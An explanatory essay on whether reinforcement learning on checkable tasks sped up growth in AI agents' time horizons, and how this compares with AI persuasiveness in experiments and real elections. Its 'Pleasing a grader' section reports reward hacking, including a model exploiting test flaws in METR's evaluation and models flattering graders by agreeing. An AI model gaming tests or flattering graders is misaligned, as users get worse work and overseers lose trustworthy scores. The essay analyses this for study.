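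An agent may run hundreds of commands in one attempt at a task, whereas a math problem needs only one answer. The developer gives each attempt its own copy of the environment, lets the agent work, and then tests the result. The training update applies the score to everything the agent wrote, but not to text that came from the computer, such as error messages, because the model didn't choose it. With one score for so many actions, it is hard to credit the right ones. Developers also need many tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025.

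### Did it cause the faster growth?

Time horizons used to double about every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, puts the newer pace at a doubling every 3.5 months, or about tenfold a year. It suggests that the speedup came from growth in reinforcement learning and would probably end in 2026 or 2027.

The reasoning is that a developer can expand a small part of its budget much faster than the whole. If reinforcement learning takes up 10% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share will be 25% after one year and 63% after two. The compute for reinforcement learning can't grow tenfold again the next year, because it would exceed the entire budget. DeepSeek's figures suggest that the share has been rising. Training R1 took about 5% as many chip-hours as training its base model,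 while DeepSeek reported that post-training for V3.2 cost more than 10% as much as pretraining.

A slowdown wouldn't undo the gains. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about ten times as long as at the old pace.

Growth showed no clear sign of slowing by November 2026. In January, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would put the longest time horizon somewhat below 20 hours at the end of the year. Leading agents instead reached about 40 hours, up from 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 a year earlier, which is a doubling roughly every four months. Both figures are very uncertain, though, and a slowdown that began in the autumn would be hard to detect.

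Readers of the blog post noticed a different pattern in the 80% horizons. These rose little after GPT-4, rose sharply as developers expanded reinforcement learning, and seemed to return to their old rate of growth after o3. That would fit a single large improvement better than permanently faster progress. But METR's curve tends to underestimate the 80% horizons of recent models, which may account for part of the apparent slowdown.

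The timing doesn't fit the explanation perfectly either. *METR Time Horizons* also cites an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks and shows progress becoming about twice as fast in early 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first well-known model to rely heavily on this kind of training, came out that September. If progress did speed up in early 2024, something else must have started it. But the exact date is uncertain because only a few models define the trend around that time.

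Several other causes could have contributed:

- **More computation per answer.** Ord has argued that recent progress came mainly from letting models compute for longer before they answer, which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes. It is hard to separate this from reinforcement learning, which teaches models to make good use of the extra time.
- **Better tools.** The software around a model can change its results a great deal. But when METR replaced its own evaluation software in January 2026, the switch accounted for a relatively small share of the changes in its horizon estimates.
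- **Better pretraining and midtraining.** A model that has learned from action traces succeeds more often before reinforcement learning begins, so more tasks produce a mixture of passes and fails. Here, two causes depend on each other, and asking what share belongs to each may have no good answer.
- **AI help with research.** METR examined this possibility in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Newsroom America, the assessment found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. In any case, a speed-up in late 2026 can't explain faster growth that began a year or two earlier.

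If reinforcement learning is the main cause, progress should be fastest on work that resembles the training tasks. There is some evidence for this. Naam finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predict. Real research tasks are messier than coding problems with a set of tests, so training on such problems may not help as much with research. But models also got better at METR's judgment tasks within a year, so either some of the training carries over or something else was improving the models.

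Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is therefore probably a major cause of the faster growth, though not the only one. A stronger test would measure one model's time horizon at several points during such training, with the same tools and compute limit each time. The R1-Zero experiment tracked math performance during training in a similar way.

### Persuasion over the same period

Hackenburg and colleagues used six models in their experiments with expert persuaders: ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. These include an older and a newer model from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which give some idea of whether newer models are more persuasive.

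Of the two Claude models, the newer one seems to have been more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.6 for the donation experiment because they found it consistently performed best. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, lists both Claude models as the strongest persuaders, followed by the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, therefore ranks ahead of GPT-5.4, from 2026, which suggests that a model's developer may matter more than its age.

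ChatGPT-4o is an especially useful comparison because OpenAI built that generation of models before it relied on reinforcement learning with checkable tasks. The original GPT-4o had a time horizon of less than 15 minutes, while GPT-5, which preceded GPT-5.4, reached 3.6 hours. Clark names ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 together, which suggests that persuasion has not grown as much.

The averages also suggest that the 2026 models were not much more persuasive than earlier ones. AI moved opinions by 13.9 points in the first two experiments, which mostly took place around November 2025, before Claude Opus 4.6 existed. Pooling these with the third experiment, from spring 2026, gives about 12.9 points, and the researchers found no meaningful differences between the experiments. If the newer models had been much more persuasive, the third experiment should have shown a larger effect, unless a weak new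 model offset a strong one.

The way these experiments measure persuasion may leave little room for improvement. AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, that takes

1,900 / 240 ≈ 8 minutes

of a 14-minute conversation, and the participant also has to type. Twice as much text would take longer to read than the whole conversation lasted. Even if people could absorb it, the relation between claims and persuasion implies that doubling the number of claims would add only

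4.2 × ln 2 / ln(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points

Time horizons have no comparable ceiling. A model could still improve by choosing better facts, but a roughly constant effect in a 14-minute chat doesn't show that persuasive skill has stopped growing or that training on code has made models more persuasive.

### Training a persuader the same way

Reinforcement learning can also train a persuader if a program plays the listener. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tried this using Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics. In this theory, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and chooses in advance a rule for what to reveal. The receiver understands the rule and updates its beliefs rationally.

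Suppose that 30% of a dealer's used cars are sound, and a customer will buy only if a car is at least 50% likely to be sound. With no information, the customer never buys. If the dealer reveals everything, the customer buys the 30% that are sound. But the dealer could instead use an inspection that passes every sound car and three-sevenths of the faulty ones. Then 30% + (3/7 × 70%) = 60% of the cars pass, and a car that passes has a

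30% / 60% = 50%

chance of being sound, so the customer buys it. The dealer sells twice as many cars as with full disclosure, without lying about what the inspection does.

Cheng and You took claims from online debates and earlier persuasion studies. They trained one language model, the sender, to argue for a claim. Another language model, which had 8 billion parameters and stayed unchanged during training, played the receiver and chose one of seven stances. The reward was the value to the sender of the receiver's final stance, minus the value the sender could have expected beforehand. If the stances are worth 0 to 1 in equal steps, moving the receiver from neutral to the next level of support earns about 0.17.

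After training, a model with 3 billion parameters persuaded the receiver about as well as much larger models did. It also became more persuasive with receivers it hadn't trained against, so it had learned more than one receiver's quirks. Among models without this extra training, stronger ones such as DeepSeek-R1 did considerably better than weaker ones.

All of these receivers were language models. The researchers had 45 people review 149 conversations, and concluded that the receiver's changes of mind were generally reasonable in direction and size. This review tested whether the receiver behaves plausibly, but didn't test whether the sender can persuade a person. Moore and colleagues had found that simulated listeners can respond more to bare repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, so a sender may learn tricks that would fail with people. Cheng and You's experiment shows that developers can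 make persuasion nominally checkable by substituting a model's reply for a person's opinion, but the reward is then only as good as the substitute.

### Pleasing a grader

Reinforcement learning might accidentally make models more persuasive if it taught them to work out what somebody wants and provide it. On checkable tasks, however, the model has to satisfy a grader rather than a listener.

A model can score well without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose an agent has learned that its grader counts passing tests, while its user wants code that colleagues can read. It can score well by writing an unreadable program that passes, which leaves the user worse off. Even when the grader is a person, a model may please them just by agreeing.

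Persuading people and earning reward are the same skill when the person being persuaded also supplies the reward, as in training on listeners' changes of opinion. They have little in common in coding tasks, where tests determine the reward. Reward-seeking may matter more for autonomous competence. A model that prioritizes satisfying the grader over helping the user has an incentive to exploit flaws in the tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation, so its scores could rise faster than its usefulness.

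### Do high scores carry over to the real world?

It is hard to know whether a high test score predicts real-world success on tasks that a program can't check. Tadepalli argued in November 2026 that persuasion is a rare exception. It is a "fuzzy" skill, with no automatic test of success, but researchers can compare experimental results with what happens in elections and on social media. If models that persuade people in experiments have little effect outside them, high scores on other fuzzy tasks, such as AI research, may also be misleading.

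Tadepalli finds little sign of real-world influence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms, with no visible benefit. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT described five. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread, and many operators had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else did. Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test persuasion in "easy mode", where participants trust the AI by default and have agreed to pay attention.

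The election results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a persuasive chatbot could have almost no effect on a poll. In the campaign where 1.7% of voters replied to the chatbot, texting 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies. Even if the chatbot won over one in five of those people, which would be impressive, it would gain 340 votes, or 0.34% of the people it texted. Polls in key races were off by about four points, so nobody would notice the gain. The chatbot doesn't seem to have been bad at conversation either, since 10% to 20% of the people who replied kept talking for an hour or more, over four times as long as a typical conversation in the experiments.

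It would also help to know how many voters reply when a person texts them. If about 2% do, the low figure reflects text messaging more than AI. The eight-week field experiment is better evidence for Tadepalli's view, because its chatbot already had people's attention and still barely changed their opinions.

So the comparison mostly shows that the experiments leave out a large part of real persuasion. Benchmarks for agents have a similar weakness. In Naam's comparison, the equivalent check for software, results were also much better on tidy tasks than in ordinary work. Tadepalli's warning about AI research seems sound for that reason, even if the midterms are a poor test of how persuasive chatbots are.

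### Three ways to read the change

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The evidence since then can be interpreted in at least three ways.

One reading is that the gap is closing. Since GPT-4, agents have gone from completing tasks that take a person a few minutes to tasks that take about a working week, while the persuasive effect of leading models seems to have changed little between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. This reading fits well if autonomous competence means finishing tidy software tasks. But persuasion is measured in points on an attitude scale and competence in hours of human work, so comparing them can't show how large the gap is. The persuasion measure may also be close to its ceiling.

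**On one view, models are now strong wherever a program can grade their work and weaker elsewhere.** This explains why agents do better on coding problems than at designing evaluations, and Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as unsurprised that they fall short on open-ended tasks. Persuasion in conversation is an exception, since models are better at it than champion debaters even though no program can check it. The exception makes sense if quick feedback from people can partly replace an automatic check, and if the training text already contains the facts that persuade people. The difference between strong and weak areas would then depend on how quickly and easily anyone can tell whether an attempt succeeded, with automatic checks as the extreme case.

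Persuasion and autonomous competence probably share a foundation in general knowledge and language, so better models might be better at both. Larger models were more persuasive in the *Science* study, and Cheng and You found the same of stronger models with simulated listeners. But recent training seems to have added much more to autonomous competence. GPT-5.4 apparently wasn't more persuasive than the older Claude Opus 4.1, and ChatGPT-4o was still competitive at persuasion despite its short time horizon.

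The second reading fits the evidence best, provided that it includes easily collected human feedback. It also gives a different prediction from the others for month-long influence campaigns, which combine persuasion with a long task whose success nobody can check quickly. If the gap is simply closing, or if both abilities rise together, agents should soon run such campaigns about as well as they write software. If feedback limits progress, they should remain much worse at campaigns than at software, however well they argue in a single conversation.
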